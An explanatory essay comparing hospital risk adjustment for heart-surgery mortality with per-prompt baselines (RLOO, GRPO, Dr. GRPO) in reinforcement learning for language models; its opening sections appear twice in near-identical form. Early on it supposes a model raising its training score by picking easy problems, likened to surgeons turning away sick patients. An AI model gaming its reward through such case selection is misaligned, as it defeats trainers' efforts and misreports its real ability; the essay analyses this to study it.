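# Group-Relative Advantages as Risk Adjustment: Do Per-Prompt Baselines Stop AI Training from Favouring Easy Tasks?

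## What do risk adjustment and per-prompt baselines have in common?

Risk adjustment is a statistical method for judging hospitals and surgeons by their patients' outcomes while allowing for how ill the patients were before treatment. Per-prompt baselines are used in training language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the training procedure makes the better ones more likely. Both methods account for differences in difficulty, because a good raw score can come from skill or from easy cases.

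California publishes death rates for coronary artery bypass graft surgery, which uses a vessel from elsewhere in the body to route blood around a blocked heart artery. In 2023, 264 patients died in 13,043 such operations, a rate of 2.02%. The California Department of Health Care Access and Information's *Technical Note for The California Report on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (2025) sorts these patients into ten equal-sized groups by their risk before surgery. The highest-risk group had 139 deaths among 1,303 patients, more than half the total, while the lowest-risk group had 4 among 1,305. A surgeon of average skill would therefore have a death rate of about 0.3% if they operated only on patients in the lowest-risk group, and almost 11% if they operated only on those in the highest.

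A language model's share of correct answers likewise depends on the mix of problems it is given. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 10% of hard ones. It scores 74% on a set of eighty easy problems and twenty hard ones, but the same model scores 26% if the proportions are reversed. If the model could pick its own problems, and training simply reinforced whatever led to a high score, it could learn to pick easy ones. The medical counterpart is turning away the sickest patients. Both are forms of case selection, which means improving one's record by choosing which cases to take.

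### Observed and expected deaths

Risk adjustment compares each outcome with the outcome expected for a case of that severity. Without this adjustment, providers who treat the most serious cases "necessarily appear to have low quality", as Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) write in *Is More Information Better?*, a study of published "report cards" on heart surgery.

Risk adjustment starts with data on each patient's condition before the operation. Hospitals in New York, which has run the best-known of these programmes, send the state about 40 risk factors per patient. Statisticians then fit a logistic regression, a formula that estimates a patient's probability of death from these factors. Each factor multiplies the odds of dying. In California's model for 2023, one more year of age multiplies them by 1.05, being on dialysis by 1.73, and cardiogenic shock at the time of surgery (when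 the heart is failing to pump enough blood) by 4.17. The model is fairly good at telling patients apart. In about 83% of pairs of one patient who died and one who lived, it had given the higher risk to the one who died.

Adding up the predicted probabilities for all of a provider's patients then gives the expected number of deaths. Ten patients with a 5% risk each, for example, add half a death in total. According to the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018), this number estimates how the provider's patients would have fared if the provider had performed exactly like the state as a whole. Dividing observed deaths by expected deaths gives the observed-to-expected ratio. A ratio above one means that more patients died than their predicted risks account for. Multiplying the ratio by the statewide death rate gives the risk-adjusted mortality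 rate, which is a percentage.

Two hypothetical surgeons illustrate the effect. Each operates on 200 patients, some with a 1% risk of death and some with a 6% risk, in a state where the overall death rate is 2%.

- Surgeon A treats 160 low-risk and 40 high-risk patients. The expected number of deaths is 1.6 + 2.4 = 4. Five patients die.
- Surgeon B treats 40 low-risk and 160 high-risk patients. The expected number is 0.4 + 9.6 = 10. Eight patients die.

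A's raw rate is much lower than B's, at 2.5% against 4%. The observed-to-expected ratios are 5/4 = 1.25 for A and 8/10 = 0.8 for B, which makes the risk-adjusted rates 2.5% for A and 1.6% for B, so B looks safer after adjustment.

Risk adjustment can reverse the ranking of real hospitals in the same way. In 2023, 2.27% of bypass patients died at UC Davis Medical Center, compared with 1.76% at Temecula Valley Hospital. But UC Davis had sicker patients, with an expected death rate of 3.22% compared with 1.28% at Temecula Valley. After adjustment, the rates were 1.43% at UC Davis and 2.79% at Temecula Valley. I would not choose a hospital based on that difference, since it rests on two deaths at one hospital and three at the other.

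## What do risk adjustment and per-prompt baselines have in common?

Risk adjustment is a statistical method for judging hospitals and surgeons by their patients' outcomes while allowing for how ill the patients were beforehand. Per-prompt baselines are used in training language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Both methods account for differences in difficulty between cases, because a good raw score can come from skill or from easy cases.

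California publishes death rates for coronary artery bypass graft surgery, which uses a vessel from elsewhere in the body to route blood around a blocked heart artery. The state counted 13,043 of these operations in 2023, and 264 of the patients died, a rate of 2.02%. The California Department of Health Care Access and Information's *Technical Note for The California Report on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (2025) sorts the patients into ten equal groups by their risk before surgery. In the lowest-risk group, 4 of 1,305 patients died. In the highest-risk group, 139 of 1,303 died, more than half of all the deaths. A surgeon of average skill would therefore have a death rate of about 0.3% if all their patients were like those in the lowest-risk group, and almost 11% if all were like those in the highest.

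A language model's share of correct answers behaves the same way. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 10% of hard ones. It scores 74% on a set of eighty easy problems and twenty hard ones, but the same model scores 26% if the proportions are reversed. If the model could pick its own problems, and training reinforced whatever led to a high score, it could raise its score with little effort by picking easy ones. The medical counterpart is turning away the sickest patients. Both are examples of case selection, which means improving one's record by choosing which cases to take.

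### Observed and expected deaths

Risk adjustment compares each outcome with the outcome expected for a case of that severity. The basic reason for doing this is that providers who treat the most serious cases would otherwise "necessarily appear to have low quality", as Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) write in *Is More Information Better?*, a study of published "report cards" on heart surgery.

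Risk adjustment starts with data on each patient's condition before the operation. Hospitals in New York, which has perhaps the best-known of these programmes, report about 40 risk factors per patient to the state. Statisticians then fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a patient's characteristics into a probability of death. Each characteristic multiplies the odds of dying by some amount. In California's model for 2023, one more year of age multiplies them by 1.05, dialysis by 1.73, and cardiogenic shock (dangerously low blood pressure from a failing heart) at the time of surgery by 4.17. The model is fairly good at telling patients apart. When a patient who died is paired with one who lived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died in about 83% of pairs.

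Adding up the predicted probabilities for all of a provider's patients then gives the expected number of deaths. Ten patients who each have a 5% risk, for example, add half a death to the total. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) describes this number as an estimate of how the provider's patients would have fared if the provider had performed exactly like the state as a whole. Dividing observed deaths by expected deaths gives the observed-to-expected ratio, and a ratio above one means more deaths than the mix of patients explains. Multiplying the ratio by the statewide death rate gives the risk-adjusted mortality rate, which is a percentage.

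For example, two hypothetical surgeons each operate on 200 patients, some with a 1% risk of death and some with a 6% risk, in a state where the overall death rate is 2%.

- Surgeon A treats 160 low-risk and 40 high-risk patients. The expected number of deaths is 1.6 + 2.4 = 4. Five patients die.
- Surgeon B treats 40 low-risk and 160 high-risk patients. The expected number is 0.4 + 9.6 = 10. Eight patients die.

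A looks much safer than B on raw rates, at 2.5% against 4%. The observed-to-expected ratios are 5/4 = 1.25 for A and 8/10 = 0.8 for B. These give risk-adjusted rates of 2.5% for A and 1.6% for B, so B looks safer after adjustment.

Risk adjustment can reverse the order of real hospitals in the same way. At UC Davis Medical Center 2.27% of these patients died in 2023, against 1.76% at Temecula Valley Hospital. But UC Davis had sicker patients, with an expected rate of 3.22% against Temecula Valley's 1.28%, so its adjusted rate was 1.43% and Temecula Valley's was 2.79%. That difference is too weak a basis for choosing a hospital, because it rests on two deaths at one and three at the other. California therefore rates a hospital "Better" or "Worse" only when the whole 95% confidence interval around its adjusted rate lies on one side of the state average. It rated both hospitals "Average", along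 with 110 of the other 117.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning for language models, the trainer (the people and software running the process) draws a prompt, which is a task for the model. The model produces an attempt, which is one complete response, and a checker assigns it a reward. For a mathematics problem, the checker may compare the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it may run tests. The reward in these cases is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. When no such check exists, trainers often use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

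The rewards then have to change the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible attempt, and its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. For any attempt, one can calculate the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that this attempt becomes more likely. The policy gradient multiplies that direction by the reward and averages over many attempts ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions). Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the simplest version, an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, as

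∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the attempt, R the reward, π the model with parameters θ, and J the average reward over the prompts that the trainer draws. E denotes an average over prompts and attempts.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule makes every correct attempt more likely and does nothing directly about the wrong ones. It is also noisy, because each update is based on a small sample of attempts. The standard remedy is to first subtract a number, called the baseline, from the reward. The result is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the average update, provided the baseline does not depend on the attempt it applies to.

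Possible baselines differ in how much they allow for difficulty. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one, the running average of all rewards during training. Using it is like judging every surgeon against the statewide death rate. If the running average is 0.5, most attempts at an easy prompt score above it and most attempts at a hard prompt score below it, however well the model did compared with its usual performance on that prompt.

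Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences, instead trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. This approach most closely resembles the hospital's regression, which also predicts an outcome from the features of the case. However, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, notes that the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires substantial additional memory and computation.

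Alternatively, the trainer can use fewer resources by giving the model the same prompt eight or sixty-four times and using the average reward as the baseline. No hospital can do this with a patient. The attempts form a group, and an advantage measured against their average is a group-relative advantage.

### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Three methods based on this idea appear repeatedly in the literature. G is the number of attempts in the group, Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage.

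REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each attempt with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, attempt i included, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", leaves out the division:

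Aᵢ = Rᵢ − group mean

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are correct. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for rewards of 1 and 0, with k successes in G attempts, as √(k(G − k))/G. Here that is √12/8, or about 0.433. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven attempts from each attempt's reward. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, because one of the other seven succeeded, and a wrong attempt has an advantage of 0 − 2/7, because two did. The last two columns of the table give the same calculations for an easier prompt, on which six of the eight attempts succeed.

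| Method | 2 of 8 succeed: correct attempt | 2 of 8 succeed: wrong attempt | 6 of 8 succeed: correct attempt | 6 of 8 succeed: wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 | +0.29 | −0.86 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Under all three methods, a correct attempt at the harder prompt gets a positive advantage three times as large as a correct attempt at the easier one, and a failure at the easier prompt gets a negative advantage three times as large as a failure at the harder one. Risk adjustment has a similar effect on a surgeon's record, where the death of a low-risk patient counts heavily against the surgeon and the death of a very ill one counts much less. In every column pair, the advantages also sum to zero over the group. For Dr. GRPO on the harder prompt, the two successes add 2 × 0.75 and the six failures subtract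 6 × 0.25, which is the same amount. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

In the table, each Dr. GRPO figure is 7/8 of the RLOO figure before rounding, and in general the factor is (G − 1)/G. This constant factor only rescales the training steps, whose size the trainer sets anyway, and Han and Hu call the two methods practically equivalent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each prompt weighs in training, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt.

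RLOO is the oldest of the three. In a 2019 workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling used several samples for the same input as baselines for one another. They applied their methods to the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to language models in February 2024. They scored attempts with a reward model, and RLOO outperformed PPO on all the datasets and models they tried.

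GRPO dates from the same month. *DeepSeekMath* reports training on about 144,000 mathematics questions with 64 attempts at each. A reward model again scored the attempts, and every token (word or piece of a word) received the advantage of its whole attempt. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Dr. GRPO followed in March 2025. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the division by the standard deviation, which they blamed for a "question-level difficulty bias", and a separate division by the length of the attempt, which had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. The family remains in use. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trains models with both GRPO and RLOO and describes them as commonly used.

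### Matching the parts

Both methods compare an outcome with what was expected for that particular case. Medical risk adjustment divides the outcome by the expectation, while the training methods subtract the expectation from the outcome, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. Surgeon A above has a ratio of 1.25, or one death more than expected, and both figures show a worse result than expected.

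A more important difference is where the expectation comes from. Risk adjustment calculates a surgeon's expected deaths from the results of everyone in the state who operated on similar patients, so a good surgeon can have fewer deaths than expected year after year. A per-prompt baseline calculates a model's expected reward from its own attempts at the same prompt. Those attempts can't beat their own average as a group, so their advantages sum to zero. The advantages therefore measure each attempt against the others, not the model's overall performance, as risk adjustment does for a surgeon.

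The hospital's regression can also miss differences between patients. As Dranove and colleagues point out, analysts can adjust only for what they can observe, and a doctor at the bedside usually knows more about a patient than the database does. Repeating a prompt avoids this problem, because all eight attempts share everything that makes the prompt hard, whether or not anybody has recorded it. But eight attempts are a small sample. A model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight in about one group in ten, and the group's average will then put its expected reward on the prompt at zero.

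| | Heart surgery with risk adjustment | Training with a per-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The case | A patient | A prompt |
| Who treats it | A surgeon or hospital | The model, in a group of G attempts |
| The expected result | The patient's predicted probability of death | The average reward on that prompt |
| Where the expectation comes from | A regression fitted to patients across the state | The model's own attempts at the same prompt |
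| Who chooses the case | Doctors and hospitals, together with patients; they can decline a case | The trainer |

The two systems differ most in the last row. Risk adjustment has to work on people who can recognise a difficult case in advance and turn it away, whereas in the training described so far the model receives whatever prompt the trainer draws. We still need to establish whether a per-prompt baseline removes the gain from easy tasks, and whether it still does so once the model can choose its tasks, refuse them or write them itself.

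## Does a per-prompt baseline cancel the bonus for easy tasks?

As long as the trainer draws the prompts, training gives a model no incentive to prefer easy ones, with or without a baseline. Easy prompts bring in more reward, but the model's attempts don't affect which prompt comes next, so it can't get more reward by seeking out easy ones. The extra reward only makes the updates noisier. A per-prompt baseline removes much of that noise, but there was no bias towards easy prompts for it to correct.

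### Why the average update stays the same

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward adds one term to the update: −b times the direction that makes the attempt more likely. To see what this term averages to, weight each possible attempt y at prompt x by its probability. Leaving out the minus sign,

Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇ log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. The last step works because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, whatever the model's parameters are. Raising the probability of some attempts lowers that of others by the same total, so multiplying all these directions by the same constant still gives an average of zero.

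The number b can come out of the sum only if it is the same for every attempt y. A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, or on other attempts at it, but not on the attempt it applies to. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the attempt's own reward would make every advantage zero and stop learning. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that breaking this condition biases the gradient and can produce a worse final model.

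RLOO meets the condition, because it averages only the other attempts. The group mean in Dr. GRPO and GRPO includes the attempt's own reward and so breaks it. But independence is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, as *Le Critique* (2026) notes, and here the violation is harmless. Write bᵢ for the mean reward of the other G − 1 attempts. The rewards of the whole group then add up to Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so

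Rᵢ − group mean = Rᵢ − (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) / G = ((G − 1) / G) · (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

This is the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, a factor that is the same on every prompt, easy or hard. (GRPO's further division by the standard deviation does not have this property.)

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the same update as an average over all pairs of attempts in the group. Each pair contributes half the difference between the two rewards, multiplied by the difference between the two directions. A pair with one success and one failure moves the model towards the success and away from the failure, and a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. Since both attempts in a pair answer the same prompt, the prompt's general difficulty does not enter the comparison.

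The objective leads to the same conclusion. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is J = Σ D(x) p(x), where D(x) is how often the trainer draws prompt x and p(x) is the model's success rate on it. The trainer sets D(x), so the gradient is Σ D(x) ∇p(x). This depends on how the success rate changes with the model's parameters, and a high success rate does not by itself increase a prompt's contribution. If the model chose its tasks, D(x) would also depend on the parameters, and the model could raise J by picking prompts with a high p(x).

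The assumption that attempts come from exactly the model being trained often fails in practice, because many systems generate them with separate software or slightly older parameters. Trainers correct for this by weighting each attempt by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the system that generated it, and they usually cap extreme ratios. Han and Hu show that after capping, adding a constant to every reward changes the average update. Subtracting the group mean removes that constant, so here the baseline does more than reduce noise. If the trainer caps the ratios token by token, a separate bias generally remains unless the trainer also centres the directions.

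### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose the trainer draws two prompts equally often, and the model succeeds at one 90% of the time and at the other 20%. The table shows what an attempt earns with no baseline, with the average reward over both prompts (0.55) as the baseline, and with each prompt's own success rate as the baseline. The last row would vary a little in real training because the group mean only approximates the success rate.

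| Baseline | Easy: correct | Easy: wrong | Easy: average | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average over both prompts | +0.45 | −0.55 | +0.35 | +0.45 | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| Per prompt | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The first two rows seem to favour the easy prompt. Without a baseline, the average reward per attempt is 0.9 on the easy prompt and 0.2 on the hard one. With the shared baseline, the average advantage is positive on the easy prompt and negative on the hard one. With the per-prompt baseline, a correct answer to the hard prompt gets eight times the advantage of a correct answer to the easy one, and the average advantage is zero on both.

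Yet all three rows produce the same average update. We can check this in a simplified model that Bay and Yearick use, where a single adjustable number controls the success rate on each prompt. The direction is then 1 − p for a correct attempt and −p for a wrong one. On the easy prompt, the average update without a baseline is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the per-prompt baseline it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. On the hard prompt it is 0.16 either way. The baseline does change which attempts the update comes from. On the easy prompt, all of the update comes from successes without a baseline, but nine-tenths of it comes from the rare failures with one.

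### Why less noise still matters

These averages assume an unlimited number of attempts, but a real training step uses only a few per prompt. In 43% of groups, the model in the example answers the easy prompt correctly all eight times. Without a baseline, training then makes those eight answers more likely and makes others less likely, even though some that weren't sampled may be just as good. With the per-prompt baseline, the group produces no update. The same parameters also produce the answers to every other prompt, so a random update from an easy prompt can undo something the model has just learned on a hard one.

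As a rough estimate, if the size of an attempt's direction is unrelated to whether the attempt is correct, the average squared size of its update is proportional to the success rate p without a baseline, and to p(1 − p) with p as the baseline. The baseline reduces this factor from 0.9 to 0.09 for the easy prompt, but only from 0.2 to 0.16 for the hard one. Easy prompts therefore do dominate the updates when there is no baseline, but mostly with noise that cancels out in the long run.

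Zhou and colleagues measured the noise in a small language model's updates on 500 arithmetic questions by comparing the error in the estimated gradient under three baselines: zero, the mean score of the other attempts at the same question, and the model's true success rate on each question, which a trainer would not normally know. The zero baseline gave the largest error in every setting. With eight attempts per question, the error under the group mean was close to the error under the true success rate, and with 32 or 64 attempts the two were nearly indistinguishable.

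Their formula also includes noise from the random choice of prompts, which no baseline removes. This noise shrinks only when a batch includes more prompts. If the total number of attempts is fixed, larger groups therefore improve the baseline but leave fewer prompts in the batch. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, groups of 32 gave the best accuracy at most stages of training, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

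Han and Hu explain that the least noisy baseline gives more weight to the rewards of attempts with larger directions. Longer answers tend to have larger directions, and length often goes together with reward, so the mean reward may be far from the best baseline. In the simplified model above, the per-prompt baseline makes updates on the easy prompt noisier, raising their variance from 0.0009 to 0.0576, because it puts nearly all the weight on rare failures with large directions. This imbalance should usually be milder in a language model, which spreads its probability over far more possible answers. Zhou and colleagues' measurements show a clear gain.

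A baseline also changes more than noise over a whole training run. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared two baselines that produced equal variance, one above and one below the least noisy value, and found that learning still went differently. With a low baseline, almost every attempt gets a positive advantage, so training commits early to whatever it has already tried. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that limiting this early commitment may matter more than reducing variance. The proof above covers only the average of a single update, and two training runs with the same average update at every point can still end with different policies.

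Despite its title, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't contradict the proof, because its result concerns only groups that contain both successes and failures. On the hard prompt in the example, about 83% of groups of eight are mixed. Their mean reward averages 0.24, so correct attempts in them get a smaller advantage than they would if the baseline were the true success rate of 0.2. But nearly all the other groups consist of eight failures and have a mean of zero, so the average over all groups is still exactly 0.2. Yang and colleagues also say that the error averages zero over all groups. They propose giving hard prompts extra weight, which improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement is a reason to consider changing the objective, but it doesn't show that the baseline favours easy prompts.

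### The model's own record or everyone's results?

A hospital's expected deaths are calculated from other providers' patients, whereas the group mean is calculated from the same model's attempts at the same prompt, so unrecorded difficulty can't distort it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the group mean to PPO's value model, whose estimate of a prompt's difficulty can be wrong.

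The drawback is that each attempt is compared only with the same model's other attempts. A second, weaker model that succeeds at the easy prompt 50% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time also has an average advantage of zero on both, so advantages can't rank the two models. They can't track progress either. If the first model improves from 20% to 60% on the hard prompt, the advantage of a correct attempt falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average stays at zero. Similarly, a hospital judged against its own current results could have twice the state's death rate and still look average.

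None of this is a problem for the update, which only has to compare each attempt with the same model's usual attempts. Comparing models requires a baseline from outside the model being judged, such as other models' success rates on the same prompts.

Trainers can also combine the model's record on one prompt with its record on others. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) move each prompt's mean part of the way towards the batch mean, because a mean of four attempts is unreliable and the other prompts provide some information about what to expect. The method moves the prompt means further when they are less reliable and when the prompts really differ less in difficulty. In four experiments, it reduced gradient variance by 11% to 67% compared with RLOO.

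Like the shared baseline in the table, this blended baseline gives easy prompts a positive average advantage and hard prompts a negative one, but both are closer to zero. The average update still does not change, because the baseline leaves out the attempt's own reward. A trainer who draws the prompts can therefore choose a baseline purely for how much noise it removes.

### Luck within a group

Attempts at the same prompt face the same difficulty but not always the same circumstances. When a model uses software tools, a database request may fail in one attempt but not the next, and an unreliable checker may mark one of two identical answers right and the other wrong. Comparing each attempt's score with the group mean doesn't separate bad luck from bad work. Hospital risk adjustment similarly accounts for the patient's condition before surgery but not for a power cut during it.

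*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies a remedy called pairing, in which all attempts in a group face the same schedule of faults. Sakib proves that RLOO's average update equals the true gradient with or without pairing, so luck in the schedule adds noise but doesn't favour easy or hard prompts. Pairing also removes the variance in reward differences that comes from different schedules. In his simulated office, where a model handled orders and customer requests, schedules accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in rewards under tool faults at the start of training.

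However, fairer comparisons do not always make updates less noisy. Sakib derives an exact condition for a checker that sometimes marks correct work as wrong, and gives a counterexample in which pairing makes reward differences 9% less variable but more than doubles the variance of the update. With a shared schedule, one checker error can mark every success in a group as wrong, so the group's entire update appears or disappears at once.

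The experiments used a model with two billion parameters, eight attempts per prompt and three training runs for each design. When the checker wrongly failed 10% of correct results, 56% of the groups with eight correct attempts received unequal rewards, so training penalised correct work. With pairing, none of these groups received unequal rewards. At the eight stages of training that Sakib examined, pairing reduced the variance of the gradient by 21% to 30% under checker errors and by 40% to 63% under tool faults.

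The effect on learning was less clear. Sakib had set a target in advance of an average gain of at least 0.03 in success over the course of training, with a gain in all three runs. Under tool faults the average gain was 0.037, but one run showed a slight loss. Under checker errors the average gain was only 0.003. Final success under tool faults was 66.8% with pairing and 61.8% without. However, more than half of the paired groups under tool faults had identical rewards throughout and so gave no update, compared with about 13% of the unpaired groups. Three runs of one small model are too few to say whether pairing speeds up learning.

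### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The proof fails when an attempt's reward depends on the other attempts in its group. Trainers use such rewards to encourage variety, for instance by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest. Each attempt then affects the others' rewards, and therefore its own baseline. Because the baseline is subtracted from the reward, an attempt that raises the others' rewards lowers its own advantage.

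Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the exact effect. Up to a constant factor, the average update is

E[ (own(y) + α · ext(y)) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here own(y) is the expected reward of attempt y, and ext(y) is the expected total reward of the other attempts in its group. To raise the group's total reward, α should be +1. Training without a baseline gives α = 0. RLOO and the group mean both give α = −1/(G − 1), so lowering the others' rewards counts in an attempt's favour. If rewards do not depend on the group, ext(y) is a constant and drops out, as in the proof above. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards are therefore unaffected. Where the problem occurs, it distorts the choice between answers to the same prompt.

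Suppose a group has two equally good attempts, and each earns a bonus if they differ. Either both get the bonus or neither does, so their rewards are equal, both advantages are zero, and the bonus has no influence on training. In larger groups of G attempts, a pairwise bonus of this kind keeps a fraction (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its intended weight, which is a third with four attempts and three-sevenths with eight.

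Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions and the answers people gave in many countries. They trained a model with nine billion parameters to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many attempts would match the country's split of opinion. The reward favoured common answers but penalised an attempt for giving the same answer as others in its group.

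With two attempts per question, GRPO (here without the division by the standard deviation) raised the model's squared error on new questions from 0.20 before training to 0.49, as the model came to give the majority answer almost every time. Training without a baseline reduced the error to 0.13. Team-GRPO, a corrected method that credits each attempt with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, reduced it to 0.08. Larger groups only partly solved GRPO's problem, with an error of 0.18 for both four and eight attempts.

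## Does dividing by the standard deviation favour very easy and very hard questions?

Dividing by the standard deviation favours very easy and very hard questions in the sense that GRPO then gives more weight to a small gain in success rate on them than on questions the model solves half the time. But questions the model solves half the time still produce the largest updates, which is why some papers describe the same method as neglecting very easy and very hard ones. In experiments with language models, the division has made no consistent difference to average accuracy.

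When Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, they argued that dividing by the standard deviation favours very easy and very hard questions. If a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails at a question, the rewards in its group hardly vary, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it makes the advantages larger. Trainers had long divided advantages by a standard deviation to keep updates at a steady size, but they usually calculated it over a whole batch of prompts, so every prompt had the same divisor. GRPO calculates a separate divisor for each prompt, which gives the prompts different weights. Liu and colleagues derived the gradient of the average reward and concluded that it does not include this division.

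The case against dividing by the standard deviation rests on the formula, because the Dr. GRPO experiments do not test that change on its own. Dr. GRPO drops both this division and the division by the length of the attempt. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on questions from MATH with each method and evaluated both versions on five mathematics benchmarks. With GRPO, the model's answers kept growing longer even after rewards had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, while reasoning performance held up. A comparison on a Llama model with three billion parameters showed similar growth in length under GRPO. The division by length is the likelier cause of this growth, because it spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more words.

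### What the division does to one group

With rewards of 1 and 0, the effect is easy to work out. Suppose k of the G attempts succeed, and write σ for the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. Let s₊ be the average direction of the correct attempts and s₋ that of the wrong ones, where an attempt's direction is again the parameter change that makes it more likely. Under GRPO, a correct attempt has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ and a wrong one has −(k/G)/σ. Multiplying each advantage by its direction and averaging over the group gives

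(k/G) · (1 − k/G) · (s₊ − s₋) / σ = σ² · (s₊ − s₋) / σ = σ (s₊ − s₋)

The first step works because (k/G)(1 − k/G) equals k(G − k)/G², which is σ². Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its update is σ² (s₊ − s₋).

Bay and Yearick prove this result, which they call the group-standard-deviation identity, for groups of any size and models with any number of parameters. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, had already written GRPO's update in the same form and credited that form to earlier work. Bay and Yearick mainly add an analysis of what the identity implies for the small groups used in practice.

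GRPO and Dr. GRPO both move the model from the wrong attempts towards the correct ones, and only the multiplier on the update differs. For an evenly split group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 with GRPO's division and 0.25 without it. For a group with one success in eight, it is 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it. The division therefore narrows the relative gap between the groups, since the lopsided group has 66% of the even group's multiplier under GRPO but only 44% under Dr. GRPO.

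### The objective becomes an arcsine

In a very large group, the share of successes k/G is close to the success rate p. The average direction of the correct attempts is then close to ∇p/p, and that of the wrong attempts to −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

s₊ − s₋ = ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

Dr. GRPO multiplies this by p(1 − p), which leaves ∇p, the gradient of the success rate itself. GRPO multiplies it by √(p(1 − p)), which leaves

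∇p / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO's difficulty weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is how much a small gain in the success rate p counts. It is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues conclude that GRPO with large groups in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, whereas RLOO maximises the average of p. Their result assumes only one update from each set of attempts, and it leaves out two common additions, the cap on probability ratios and the penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

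The difficulty weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, about 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, adds 0.19 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. The extra weight therefore goes to easy prompts as much as to hard ones.

Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt every time. They can move in opposite directions when a change to the model raises the success rate on one prompt but lowers it on another. Suppose a change raises one prompt from 5% to 8% and lowers another from 50% to 45%. The average success rate falls by one percentage point, so Dr. GRPO's objective falls. GRPO's arcsine objective rises, because it gains 0.12 on the harder prompt and loses 0.10 on the other.

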